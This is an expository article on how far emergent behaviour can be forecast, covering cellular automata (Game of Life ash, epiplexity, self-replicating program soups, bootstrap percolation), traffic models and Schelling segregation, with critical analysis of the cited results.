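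The 256 rules form 88 classes when rules that differ only by mirroring or by swapping live and dead cells are grouped together. Pita ran one rule from each class from 50 random starts, on rings of 101 cells for 200 steps, and discarded the first 50 steps. The number of always-decoupled cases in the table had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of neighbouring pairs that were decoupled in the runs.

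Part of that correlation follows from the definition of the share, which is the combined frequency of those same cases. A rule with none of them must score 0%, and a rule with all sixteen must score 100%. These two groups make up 31 of the 88 classes. The 0% result is still a real prediction from the rule table, since it holds for every start and every step. The count is a rougher guide for the rules in between. Two rules with a single decoupled case scored above 30%, while four rules with two or more scored zero. Pita acknowledges that the count also doesn't predict which of Wolfram's four classes a rule belongs to.

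Pita also proposes that a rule forms self-sustaining domains only if it has at least one always-decoupled case, the decoupling persists from one step to the next, and the tiles can form a repeating chain that leaves some cells free. Rule 18 meets all three conditions and Rule 30 meets none. Rule 110 is a counterexample if "domain" has Hanson and Crutchfield's meaning, because it has no always-decoupled case, yet its 14-cell background sustains itself and carries particles. Pita acknowledges that the method misses the alternating background of Rule 54.

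Even for Rule 18 the match is loose. Four of its five decoupled cases have two live cells side by side, which never happens inside the domain, and the fifth is four dead cells in a row. If the free cells of the domain are live half the time, four dead cells occur at a quarter of all positions, close to the 26.1% of decoupled pairs that Pita measured. So the measure mostly detects empty stretches and counts about three quarters of the neighbouring pairs in the domain as coupled. Pita's method derives something from the table without running the rule, but it doesn't yet give a general way to find domains.

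### Observers who cannot afford to simulate

Learning what particles do is worthwhile only for an observer who can't just run the rule. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build a measure of information around this point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. An observer with enough computing time can forecast a Life board from Life's short rule alone, but one with less time does better to learn the common objects, their speeds and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes more memory than the rule but is quicker to apply.

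Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with a given computing budget can learn from data. From all models that run within the budget, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of that model. The unpredicted remainder counts as randomness for that observer, even if a deterministic rule produced the data.

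Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The models quickly mastered Rule 15, whose patterns are simple and periodic, and made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, which has particles, they kept improving slowly and accumulated far more epiplexity than on either other rule.

A second experiment with Rule 54 compared a model that had to predict the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The step-by-step model had probably learned to run the short rule, so it no longer needed the longer catalogue of structures.

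That drop is good evidence that the direct model had learned structure that substituted for simulation. The evidence that this structure consisted of particles and collisions is less direct, because epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not what kind.

The paper also defines emergence by comparing two observers, one with less computing power than the other, as the system gets larger. When they predict a single step, the difference between their epiplexities must stay bounded, since both can use the rule. When they predict many steps, the weaker observer's epiplexity must exceed the stronger one's by an amount that keeps growing. Life seems to fit, because a larger board has room for more kinds of object worth knowing about, but Finzi and colleagues have not proved this. Unlike Bedau's weak emergence, this definition explicitly depends on how much computing the observers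 can do.

### How full a Life board ends up

The density of live cells is an even coarser description than a list of objects. Schmickl ran Life from random starts on a 201 by 201 board with edges that wrap around. Boards that started with between about 7% and 70% of their cells live nearly always had about 2.9% live after 5,000 ticks. Boards that started below about 3% tended to die out, and nearly all of those that started above 80% did too.

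He then borrowed a formula from ecology for populations that need a minimum size to survive:

```
change in N per tick  =  R × N × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/C)
```

N is the number of live cells. The population shrinks if N is below A and otherwise moves towards C. Schmickl set C to 1,172 cells (2.9% of the board) and A to 1,000, based on what he saw in the simulations. He then chose R to give the best fit.

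Schmickl therefore put the final density into the model himself, so reproducing it does not test the model. The fitted curves do follow the course of the runs reasonably well. He reports that they also capture the collapse of very full boards, but with his constants the formula produces that collapse only from starting densities above about 99%.

He also tried to derive the final density from the rule. Cells are born with three live neighbours and die with four or more, so he reasoned that the density should settle where cells have 3.5 live neighbours out of eight on average. That gives 43.75%, about fifteen times too high. The same argument came much closer for three related rules:

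| Rule | Derived density | Observed density |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 43.75% | 2.9% |
| Birth with 3 or 4 neighbours, survival with 2 or 3 | 56% | 51% |
| Birth and survival with exactly 2 | 31% | 27% |
| Birth with 4, survival with 1 to 4 | 56% | 48% |

An intermediate model, which divided the board into empty, frozen and active areas, needed ten parameters. Schmickl could not derive seven of them from the rule. He concludes that the final density and the two collapse thresholds are good candidates for strong emergence, but concedes he has no definitive proof.

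The upper threshold is easier to explain than he suggests. On a random board where a fraction p of the cells is live, the numbers of live neighbours follow the binomial distribution. Adding up births and survivals gives the expected density one tick later:

```
28 × p³ × (1 − p)⁵ × (3 − p)
```

A board that starts with 70% of its cells alive falls to 5.4% in one tick, a start at 75% falls to 2.6%, and a start at 80% falls to 1.0%. Schmickl found that boards starting at 70% do well, those at 75% struggle and those at 80% are on the edge of extinction, as we would expect if boards below about 3% tend to die out. The comparison is rough, because the board is no longer random after one tick and the 3% threshold still comes from simulation. But one line of algebra, derived from the cell rule, accounts for most of a result that Schmickl had offered as a candidate for strong emergence.

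The formula fails to predict the final density. If we keep applying it as though the board stayed random, it settles at about 37%, but ash is not random. Every live cell in a block has three live neighbours, whereas the average on a random board with the same density (2.9%) would be about 0.23. Any argument based on average neighbourhoods misses this clustering.

The final density is still not strongly emergent, since Schmickl obtained his 2.9% by running the cell rule. He proposes treating a property as strongly emergent until someone derives it, but its status would then depend on what modellers had derived so far. It is better to say that he found no shortcut for calculating the 2.9%, which anyone can estimate by running enough random boards.

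## Random starting states: known frequencies, unknown times and places

Running many random boards gives precise averages for many properties besides the density of live cells, but it doesn't show when or where a structure will appear on a particular board.

### How random boards settle

Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, measured the settled density much more precisely than Schmickl did. They used boards up to 512 cells wide with wraparound edges, started them with 30% of the cells live, and ran them until only still lifes and oscillators remained. They estimated a final density of 0.02872 ± 0.00001 for very large boards. Schmickl's runs suggest that changing the starting density would have made little difference.

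Cornu and Hilhorst ran 40,000 boards of the largest size, and their error bar suggests that a single board typically ends within about 0.1 percentage points of this average. Someone who knows nothing about the starting cells can therefore forecast about 7,500 live cells out of 262,144, give or take a few hundred.

The same person can predict almost nothing about where those cells will be. As a soup develops, the states of distant cells become correlated, but Cornu and Hilhorst found that the range of this correlation stops growing at about 50 cells. A complete map of the ash in one corner therefore barely helps to forecast the ash several hundred cells away. The limited range is also evidence against the claim by physicist Per Bak and colleagues that Life sits exactly at a critical point, where correlations would have no such limit.

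Settling times are harder to forecast than densities. For the first thousand ticks or so, the excess over the final density shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of time. Later it shrinks exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,800 ticks. A board has settled only when its last active spot has died down, and a board of width L has a number of active spots roughly proportional to

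```
L² × e^(−t/1800)
```

The time at which this number falls to one grows as 2 × 1,800 × ln L, so each doubling of the width L adds about 2,500 ticks. Cornu and Hilhorst's simulations match this growth. If distant spots die down independently, the standard deviation of the settling time is about 2,300 ticks regardless of the board's size. A larger board therefore makes the density easier to forecast, but not the settling time.

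### A census of ash

Life enthusiasts have also counted the objects in the ash through the Catagolue census, which Adam Goucher started in 2015. Volunteers' computers fill a 16-by-16 square at random, with each cell equally likely to be live or dead, run it on an otherwise empty endless board, and identify the objects that remain. By 2 June 2026, according to LifeWiki's *Catagolue/Snippet*, they had run at least 587 trillion of these soups and found 7.3 quadrillion objects of 553,848 distinct types.

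A few types make up most of the total. LifeWiki's *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search* preserves the counts from an earlier census, which Nathaniel Johnston ran from 2009 to 2011 with 20-by-20 soups. Of the 175 billion objects in that census, 30.9% were blocks, 28.6% blinkers, 16.4% beehives and 8.6% gliders. LifeWiki's *OCA:Pedestrian Life/List of common objects* lists almost identical Catagolue shares for the first three, at 30.9%, 28.7% and 16.4%. Gliders made up 99.8% of all spaceships in both censuses.

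These shares hold only for one rule and one class of starting patterns. Pedestrian Life differs from Life only in that a dead cell with eight live neighbours also comes alive. Dead cells rarely have eight live neighbours, yet the change cuts the blinker's share by 55% and raises the block's by 20%. The class of starting patterns also affects which objects appear. According to LifeWiki's *Natural*, a spaceship called the dart has appeared in mirror-symmetric soups but, as of March 2025, never in an asymmetric one.

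Some oscillators are extremely rare. LifeWiki's *List of common oscillators* shows that blinkers make up 99% of the oscillators in Catagolue. About one oscillator in 4,100 is a pulsar, a large pattern of period 3. About one in 160 million is a queen bee shuttle, in which blocks keep a queen bee moving back and forth. The last of the 86 oscillators on the list accounts for one in 97 billion.

New types keep turning up. Catagolue (2025) listed 542,283 types from 319 trillion soups in March 2025. The next 268 trillion soups added 11,565 types, about one for every 23 billion soups. At that rate, another trillion soups should bring about 40 new types, but the census gives no idea of what they will look like.

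### Counting the patterns in a random field

A census can't measure the frequency of something it has never found. For a pattern that is already present at the start, though, we can calculate how often to expect it. Suppose the pattern specifies n cells, counting dead cells as well as live ones. In a half-full random field, any given position matches it with probability 1/2ⁿ. A field of A cells has about A positions, so

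```
expected copies  =  A / 2^n
```

The expected number of copies is at least one when n is at most the base-2 logarithm of A, which is about 398 for a square field 10⁶⁰ cells wide (10¹²⁰ cells in total). An expected count of one still leaves a 37% chance of finding no copy. We can expect the field to contain every possible arrangement of a given shape only if the shape has no more than about 390 cells, because larger shapes have so many arrangements that some would be missing by chance.

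Gosper's glider gun fits in a box of 36 by 9 cells, so n is 324, and we need about 2³²⁴, or 3 × 10⁹⁷, positions to expect one copy. Accepting any of the gun's eight rotations and reflections lowers this only to about 4 × 10⁹⁶. The random cells around the box would also wreck most of these guns within a few ticks. Adding a margin of ten dead cells on every side enlarges the box to 56 by 29 cells and raises the number of positions to about 10⁴⁸⁹, and ten cells may well be too few.

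This calculation covers only guns that exist at tick 0, but most of the structure in Life forms later. For example, an isolated block needs four live cells and a ring of twelve dead ones, so a random field starts with about one per 65,536 positions. The settled density and Johnston's census together imply roughly one block per 450 cells of ash, about 145 times as many. Blocks are more common in the ash because many starting arrangements that the counting rule excludes turn into blocks.

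A gun could also form from debris, and every start that leads to one adds to its frequency, so we can't find that frequency by counting cells in the finished gun. The census does give an upper limit. The gun is too wide for a 16-by-16 soup, so any gun Catagolue found would have formed later, and LifeWiki reports that none had appeared in an asymmetric soup by March 2025. If one soup in 100 trillion produced a gun, the chance of seeing none by then would have been about 4%. The true frequency is therefore probably lower, but the difference could be small or dozens of orders of magnitude.

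People can sometimes find a starting state that random sampling would never reach. In 2020, Oscar Cunningham used a search program to find a 16-by-16 soup that produces a spaceship called the 2-engine Cordership. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible soups of that size.

### Very sparse fields

If only a tiny fraction p of the cells starts live, a pattern with k live cells has a frequency of about pᵏ. Its dead cells barely lower that frequency, because nearly every cell is dead anyway. The patterns with the fewest live cells are therefore the most common at first.

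Since single cells and pairs die at once, the smallest survivors start from three cells. Only two three-cell arrangements last. One is an L, which has four orientations and becomes a block. The other is a straight line, called a blinker, which has two orientations. The field therefore soon has about 4p³ blocks and 2p³ blinkers per cell. If one cell in a thousand starts live (p = 0.001), there is about one block per 250 million cells and one blinker per 500 million.

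Such a field looks almost empty, but rarer clusters, such as the R-pentomino, send out gliders. On an endless field, each glider will almost certainly reach a block, a blinker or some other debris eventually. Gliders bring together material that started far apart, so the frequency of the patterns they build doesn't depend on all the necessary cells starting close together.

Nick Gotts studied what these encounters lead to and, according to LifeWiki's *Nick Gotts*, showed that sparse infinite fields produce coherent structures through self-organized construction. He attributes the complexity to networks of interactions that feed back on one another and connect small and large scales. So a very sparse start, which at first produces little except blocks and blinkers, can later develop in more complicated ways than the usual small soup.

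He also found several very small patterns whose number of live cells grows with the square of time, including one that starts with 26. At a density of one live cell in a thousand, that starting arrangement occurs about once per 10⁷⁸ positions. If it could keep growing through the debris around it, it would eventually cover an enormous area, so its frequency at the start is a poor guide to its later importance.

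### How long a rare event takes

Suppose that each trial, such as running one soup, has the same small chance q of producing the structure we want, independently of the other trials. The average wait is 1/q trials. The chance of still waiting after t trials is

```
(1 − q)^t  ≈  e^(−qt)
```

Setting this to 97.5% gives t = 0.025/q, and setting it to 2.5% gives t = 3.7/q. The middle 95% of waits therefore runs from about 0.025 to 3.7 times the average, a range of nearly 150 to 1. Half of all waits are shorter than 0.69 times the average.

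Johnston's census found 96,955 pentadecathlons, which are oscillators of period 15, in 6.4 billion soups, or about one per 66,000. That average is accurate to within about 0.3%. But in a new run of soups, the 95% range for when the first pentadecathlon will appear is between about 1,700 and 244,000 soups. A larger census would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which soups will come up.

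The average remaining wait for a structure stays the same however many soups have failed to produce it. For the pentadecathlon, it is still 66,000 soups after 200,000 without one. Running more soups at once shortens the wait in hours but doesn't change its relative spread.

### Self-replicating programs

Waiting times also matter when a rare structure can take over the rest of the system. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs. The language has ten instructions, which move two pointers, change or copy a byte, or repeat a section of code. All other byte values do nothing when the program runs.

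In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte program, runs it and splits it again. Since a program can overwrite any part of the joined code, one in the first half can copy itself over its partner. The experimenters set no goal and did not reward copying. They detected a takeover by measuring how well the whole soup could be compressed, because a soup full of near-identical programs compresses much more than a random one.

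In 1,000 runs with a low rate of random mutation, self-replicators took over in 40% of the soups within 16,000 epochs, in some cases almost at once. With only 128 epochs, they took over in 3 soups in 1,000. Both results fit a constant chance of takeover per epoch, since a chance that gives 40% within 16,000 epochs gives about 4 in 1,000 within 128. On that assumption, the average wait for a takeover is about 31,000 epochs, but 95% of waits would fall between about 800 and 116,000.

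Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly from programs modifying themselves and one another, not from random starts or mutation. Replicators took over about as often without mutation as with it. In one set of runs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, they took over about half the soups.

#### First appearance and takeover

For a takeover, a replicator has to appear and then survive long enough to spread. When the experimenters placed one hand-written replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. A lone replicator comes second in the pair in about half of its early encounters, and the other program may then destroy it before it can copy itself.

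Forecasting the start of a takeover is mostly guesswork, but once there are many copies of a replicator, forecasting their spread requires only the replicator's speed and the layout of the soup. If any two programs can meet, the replicators typically fill half of a soup of n programs in about log n epochs, because their number grows by a roughly constant factor each epoch. On a flat grid where programs meet only close neighbours, the replicators spread as a wave, and the time needed grows with the width of the grid.

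The 2024 experiment measured takeovers, so it could easily miss a replicator that soon died out. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested individual programs instead. Their detector pairs a program with random bytes, runs the pair, pairs the resulting copy with new random bytes, and continues for five generations. It repeats this several times and checks whether most of the bytes come out the same.

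With this detector they found that the first replicator appears after 2.5 million interactions on average, over 100 runs. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to testing 5 million programs. They then compared this with drawing random programs one at a time, without letting any of them interact:

| How the programs arise | Average number tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
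| Every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Bytes in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instruction half | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart. Knierim and colleagues call the last method roughly 25 times as efficient as running the soup, but the factor is about 53 by their count of programs tested.

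Interaction therefore beats uniform random sampling by a factor of about six, but does worse than sampling with a suitable mix of bytes. This weakens the 2024 conclusion that interaction is an especially powerful way to find replicators, because most of its advantage may come from changing which bytes are common. The comparison favors the sampler somewhat, since someone had to choose a good mix, but making half the bytes instructions is a simple choice.

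Another test blocked programs from building longer sequences from pieces that other programs had already copied. Replicators still appeared, with only a modest delay unless the restriction was extremely strict, but they couldn't take over the soup. An observer who watched only for takeovers would have concluded that the restriction prevented replicators from arising.

The averages from the two papers shouldn't be combined. In a soup of the 2024 size, 2.5 million interactions take about 38 epochs, far fewer than the 31,000 estimated above for a takeover. Part of the gap must come from replicators that appear and die out. But Knierim and colleagues mainly used a version of the language in which copying a byte also advances a pointer, which probably makes replicators more likely to arise by chance.

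#### What the language makes likely

The counting rule helps to explain why replicators appear so soon. One in 29 million (about 2²⁵) uniformly random 64-byte programs replicates, so drawing a replicator is about as unlikely as getting three particular bytes right. Drawing one particular program is far less likely, since there are 2⁵¹² possible programs, but many of them replicate because short pieces of code can do the copying and most of the other bytes don't matter.

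The wait for a replicator to appear is very different in other programming languages. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and nearly every soup changed within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte replicator, but a random 25-byte sequence has only a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of matching it, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰. No replicator appeared in either version, even after billions of program runs. When the researchers added one by hand, it often took over quickly.

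If they hadn't been able to write a replicator, not seeing one would have left open whether replication was rare or impossible. Knowing that the system could run any computer program would not have settled the question. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed a one-dimensional automaton that can run any program but in which no active structure can copy itself without limit. Its computing units leave marks on the cells they visit and halt if they meet each other or each other's marks, so none can pass on the information a copy would need. The wait for a replicator in such a system is infinite, and no finite run could distinguish it from a very long wait.

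### Bootstrap percolation: a local cluster that fills the grid

In bootstrap percolation, each cell of a square grid starts active with a small probability p. An inactive cell becomes active once at least two of its four neighbours (above, below, left and right) are active, and active cells stay active. The grid either fills completely or stops changing with some cells still inactive. Mathematicians have worked out how rare the local structure that decides the outcome is.

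Suppose an active square m cells wide has formed. If the row of m cells along one side contains an active cell, the whole row fills, because each cell next to an active one in that row also touches the square. The square can also cross one empty row if the next row out has an active cell, since the cell in between then has active neighbours on two opposite sides. Two consecutive empty rows stop growth in that direction, at least temporarily.

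The chance that a row of m cells is empty, with no active cell, is about e^(−pm). A small square therefore nearly always stops growing. Once its width is several times 1/p, it will almost certainly fill the grid, because empty rows of that length are so rare. Physicists call a cluster of this size a critical droplet.

Holroyd (2002), in *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation*, calculated how rare these droplets are. The chance that one grows at a given place is roughly e^(−2λ/p), where λ is a constant that reflects how hard it is to avoid two empty rows in succession at every size along the way. A grid of width L has about L² places, so the expected number of droplets is

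```
L² × e^(−2λ/p)
```

This equals one when p × ln L = λ. Holroyd proved that λ is exactly π²/18, or about 0.548. As grids get larger and p gets smaller, the chance of filling approaches 100% if p × ln L stays above this value and 0% if it stays below. The hardest part of the proof was showing that no other route to a full grid, such as two medium-sized clusters merging, is common enough to change the constant.

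The result also covers time. On an infinite grid, a given cell is likely to be active by tick t once p × ln t exceeds the same constant, and unlikely to be before then. In *Sharp metastability transition for two-dimensional bootstrap percolation with symmetric isotropic threshold rules*, Duminil-Copin and Hartarsky (2023) have since proved that a wide class of similar rules also has sharp thresholds.

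#### Why the simulations were misleading

Before Holroyd's proof, researchers had estimated λ by simulating grids up to 28,800 cells wide, and obtained 0.245 with an uncertainty of 0.015. The true value is more than twice as large, so their estimate was off by about twenty times the stated uncertainty.

The simulations correctly measured how grids of those sizes behave, but even a grid 28,800 cells wide is far too small to show the limit. *The sharp threshold for bootstrap percolation in all dimensions* (2010) gives bounds on the critical density that show why. The main term is π²/(18 ln L), and the correction subtracted from it is at least of the order of 1/(ln L)^(3/2). The ratio of a correction of that order to the main term shrinks only as 1/√(ln L), so squaring the width of the grid, from 28,800 cells to 830 million, reduces the ratio by just 29%.

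As a rough illustration, suppose that the correction has exactly this form and explains the whole difference between 0.245 and 0.548 at a width of 28,800. A simulation would then need a grid about 10¹³⁶ cells wide to get within 10% of the true constant. Forecasts also depend heavily on which constant is used. If 1% of the cells start active, the simulated constant gives a width of about 4 × 10¹⁰ cells at which grids begin to fill, while Holroyd's gives about 6 × 10²³. The real width is probably between the two, because the correction still matters at that density.

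Even someone who knew the exact threshold couldn't tell from it where the droplet will form, because that depends on the starting cells. Someone who knows all the starting cells can work out the final grid without running the rule. They can treat each active cell as a one-cell rectangle and keep merging any two rectangles that overlap, touch (even at a corner) or have a one-cell gap directly between them, replacing each pair with the smallest rectangle that contains both. The cells inside the final rectangles are exactly the ones that end up active. So a forecaster who can't locate the decisive cluster here lacks only data about the starting cells, whereas in most Life soups they would lack a shortcut even with complete data.

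#### Could something take over the ash?

Random boards in Life seem to end in ash, but nobody has ruled out a rare pattern that would spread through an infinite field of ash, as a droplet spreads through a grid. Dave Greene discussed the possibility in January 2009 in *Ash*, a newsgroup thread that Shintyakov (2008) started. Greene imagined a self-copying machine that clears the ash around it, one cell at a time, from behind a shield of blocks. On average, it would have to clear more than enough room for one copy before it hit something it couldn't handle.

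Greene thought from experience that a reliable ash cleaner was very unlikely to exist. But he pointed out that an infinite random board contains every finite pattern somewhere, so a single design that worked slightly more often than it failed might eventually dominate the board. A census of 16-by-16 soups couldn't rule this out, however many soups it covered.

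## Traffic jams, segregated neighbourhoods and flocks

Random boards in Life have predictable averages and unpredictable details, and so do many agent-based models. Three of the best known simulate cars on a road, households choosing where to live, and animals moving as a group. A few parameters often determine whether jams, segregated neighbourhoods or flocks will form, but not where a jam will form, which group will live on which street or which way a flock will move.

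### A ring road with more cars than gaps

Rule 184 is the one-lane road described earlier, in which a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. It is simple enough to work out by hand on a ring of L cells. The density ρ is the share of cells that hold a car, and it never changes. The flow is the number of cars that move at each step, divided by L.

We can count the moving cars by counting the empty cells that have a car on their left. Every other empty cell has an empty cell on its left. Therefore

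```
flow  =  (1 − ρ)  −  (pairs of adjacent empty cells) / L
```

Fukś proved in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* that if the density of cars, ρ, is above one half on a ring of L cells, all pairs of adjacent empty cells disappear within (L − 2)/2 steps. The flow is then 1 − ρ. If the density is below one half, all pairs of adjacent cars disappear, after which every car moves at every step and the flow is ρ. The long-run flow is therefore the smaller of ρ and 1 − ρ. Above one half, some cars are always blocked, so the jams never clear.

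Take a ring of ten cells with six cars (1 is a car, 0 is an empty cell, and the last cell is next to the first):

```
step 0    1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
step 1    1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0
step 2    1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0
step 3    1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
step 4    1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1
step 5    1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1
```

From step 3 onwards, no two empty cells are adjacent, and four of the six cars move at each step, which gives a flow of 0.4. The other two are stuck in a three-car jam. At each step the jam's front car drives off and another car joins the back, so the jam moves one cell to the left while the cars move right.

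We can locate this jam at any later time without running the rule. Fukś describes a blocked car as a particle that moves left one cell per step, and a surplus gap (an empty cell with another on its left) as a particle that moves right one cell per step. The two cancel when they meet. At step 0 the blocked cars are in cells 1 to 5 and the surplus gaps are in cells 8, 9 and 10. The three gaps travel round the ring and cancel the particles that started in cells 1, 2 and 3. The particles that started in cells 4 and 5 remain, and by step 1,000 they have gone round the ring exactly 100 times, so the jam then fills cells 4, 5 and 6.

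The density is enough to forecast the flow and the number of blocked cars (6 − 4 = 2), but not where they will be. Rotating the starting row by three cells leaves the density unchanged and moves the jam by three cells. The density doesn't determine the number of jams either. The row 1101011010 also has six cars, but in two jams of two cars each. These forecasts fail only because the density leaves out the cars' starting positions.

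Density also predicts the near future less well when it is close to one half. On an endless random road that is exactly half full, about 2.8% of cells are still the first of two adjacent empty cells after 100 steps, and 0.28% are after 10,000.

In *Exact results for deterministic cellular automata traffic models*, Fukś extended the result to cars that move up to m cells per step. The threshold is then 1/(m + 1), with a flow of mρ below it and 1 − ρ above it. Faster cars need more room, so jams become permanent at a lower density.

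### Random braking

On a road that follows Rule 184, every jam can be traced back to the starting row. Nagel and Schreckenberg (1992), in *A cellular automaton model for freeway traffic*, introduced a model in which jams can also start in smoothly flowing traffic. At each step, every car does the following:

1. It speeds up by one cell per step, unless it is already at top speed.
2. It slows down if necessary so as not to hit the car in front.
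3. With probability p, it slows down by one more.
4. It moves forward by its new speed.

In *The Nagel-Schreckenberg model revisited*, Schadschneider writes that a cell usually represents 7.5 metres of road, and that a step lasts about a second when the top speed is five cells per step. With p = 0 and a top speed of one, the model is Rule 184.

The random braking in step 3 makes drivers overreact. Suppose all cars travel at speed 5 with five empty cells between them, and one car brakes to 4 by chance. The gap behind it shrinks to four cells, so the next driver must slow to 4 and may by chance slow to 3. If so, the driver behind that one must slow to 3 and may slow to 2. A few overreactions in a row can bring a car to a halt, although nothing is blocking the road. Schadschneider notes that no spontaneous jams form without step 3.

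If the top speed is one, there is an exact formula for the long-run flow on a long road:

```
flow  =  ½ × (1 − √(1 − 4(1 − p)ρ(1 − ρ)))
```

At a density of 0.6 this gives 0.4 without random braking, as on the ten-cell ring, but only about 0.235 if p is 1/4. For higher top speeds, nobody had found an exact description of the model's long-run state when *Kardar-Parisi-Zhang Universality of the Nagel-Schreckenberg Model* (2019) appeared, so researchers simulate or approximate it. For a top speed of two, Schadschneider almost reproduced the simulated flow by treating groups of four neighbouring cells exactly and the links between groups approximately.

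Schadschneider reports that random braking also makes the sharp transition at 1/(m + 1) gradual as soon as p is above zero. Balouchi and Browne (2015), in *Finite Size Effects in the Nagel-Schreckenberg Traffic Model*, found that distinct jams form within freely flowing traffic at high top speeds, whereas jammed and free cars are not clearly separated at low top speeds.

No formula of this kind can predict where a jam will start. All cells of the ring are alike, so a forecaster who doesn't know the starting row and the random numbers has to treat every place as equally likely.

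### Twenty-two cars on a circular track

Some traffic engineers believed that a bottleneck caused every real jam, even if nobody had found it. The physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues tested this by putting 22 cars on a flat, 230-metre circular track and asking the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h, as the Institute of Physics announced in *An accident?* (2008). Traffic flowed freely at first, but small changes of speed travelled back from car to car until some cars briefly stopped.

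Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues report runs with different numbers of cars in *Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment*. A model in which drivers adjust their speed to the gap ahead put the critical number at about 20. No jam formed with 20 cars, but jams formed with 22 and 23, a few minutes to about ten minutes after the start. The jams moved backwards at about 20 km/h, as jams on real motorways do. In the 23-car run, one slow driver dissolved the jam, but it soon formed again.

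The model was therefore good at predicting how many cars it would take to cause a jam, but exactly when the jam would form was much harder to predict. In the 22-car run, dense patches formed and dissolved several times before the cars settled into a fast, nearly uniform flow. Only a dense patch that appeared during this phase grew into a lasting jam. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009), in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, interpret this phase as metastable, meaning that it can last for a while but a suitable disturbance will end it.

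In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment on a 314-metre circle inside a baseball stadium, with 10 to 40 cars. On the second day, traffic flowed freely with 25 cars and jams formed in sessions with 28 or more, which puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. In sessions with 28 to 30 cars, they observed both free and jammed flow at the same density. Knowing the exact density in that range is therefore not enough to predict whether traffic will be jammed at a given moment.

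### Schelling's model of segregation

In the late 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling used pennies and nickels on graph paper to study how neighbourhoods become segregated. Each coin represented a resident of one of two types. A resident is unhappy if the share of neighbours of the same type is below a threshold τ, and unhappy residents move. A lower τ means more tolerance. *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues, 2012) reports that when Schelling's residents wanted half their neighbours to be like them, they ended up with about 80% on average.

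More than forty years passed before anyone proved how large the uniform neighbourhoods become under rules close to Schelling's. Brandt and colleagues placed n residents on a ring, gave each a random type, and counted the w nearest residents on each side as neighbours. They set τ to one half. At each step, two randomly chosen residents swap places if they are of opposite types and both unhappy.

The proof relies on runs of at least w + 1 residents of the same type, called firewalls. Everyone in a firewall has at least w neighbours of that type out of 2w, so nobody in it ever wants to leave. A growing neighbourhood of one type therefore stops when it reaches a firewall of the other.

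For large w, firewalls are rare at the start. With w = 20, a given stretch of 21 people has about a one in a million chance of being uniform. But stretches with a modest surplus of one type are common, and the minority residents in them are unhappy and tend to swap out. Brandt and colleagues proved that a block of 6w people produces a firewall of a given type with probability at least a constant divided by w. One should therefore form within a number of blocks proportional to w, which is a distance proportional to w².

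The average uniform run is therefore at most proportional to w², however large the ring is. Later work lowered this bound to one proportional to w. For the same w, a town of a million and a town of ten thousand have runs of about the same length. Schelling could not have seen this in his experiments with a few dozen residents.

#### When more tolerance means more segregation

The result changes sharply if residents are slightly more tolerant. Barmpalias and colleagues proved that, on the ring, the typical run grows exponentially with w if τ is between about 0.353 and 0.5. Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2015) describe this theorem in *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals*.

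Immorlica and colleagues then proved a similar result for a grid, where a neighbourhood is a square of 2w + 1 by 2w + 1 cells. In their version, an unhappy resident leaves the city and a newcomer of the other type moves in. If τ is slightly below one half, the typical radius of a uniform region is about

```
e^(c × (1 − 2τ)² × w²)
```

where c is a positive constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Lowering τ makes the exponent larger, so greater tolerance produces larger segregated regions.

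This happens because tolerant residents are rarely unhappy at the start. With w = 10, a neighbourhood has 441 residents. On a random grid, about one resident in 60 is unhappy if τ is 0.45, but only about one in 90,000 if it is 0.40. Most unhappy residents cause only a few moves nearby. Occasionally a neighbourhood is so lopsided that the minority leaves, which makes more minority residents unhappy just outside it. The uniform region then keeps growing until it meets a region of the other type. Each region can spread further when these starting points are rarer.

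The trend can't continue all the way down. If τ is below one quarter, almost nobody ever moves and the city stays as mixed as it began. The outcome also depends on who may move and on whether both types are equally tolerant:

| Setting | Rule for moving | Required share τ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Unhappy pairs swap | One half | Runs proportional to w |
| Ring | Unhappy pairs swap | About 0.353 to 0.5 | Runs exponential in w |
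| Grid | Newcomers replace unhappy residents | Slightly below one half | Regions exponential in w² |
| Grid | Newcomers replace unhappy residents | Below one quarter | Almost no change |
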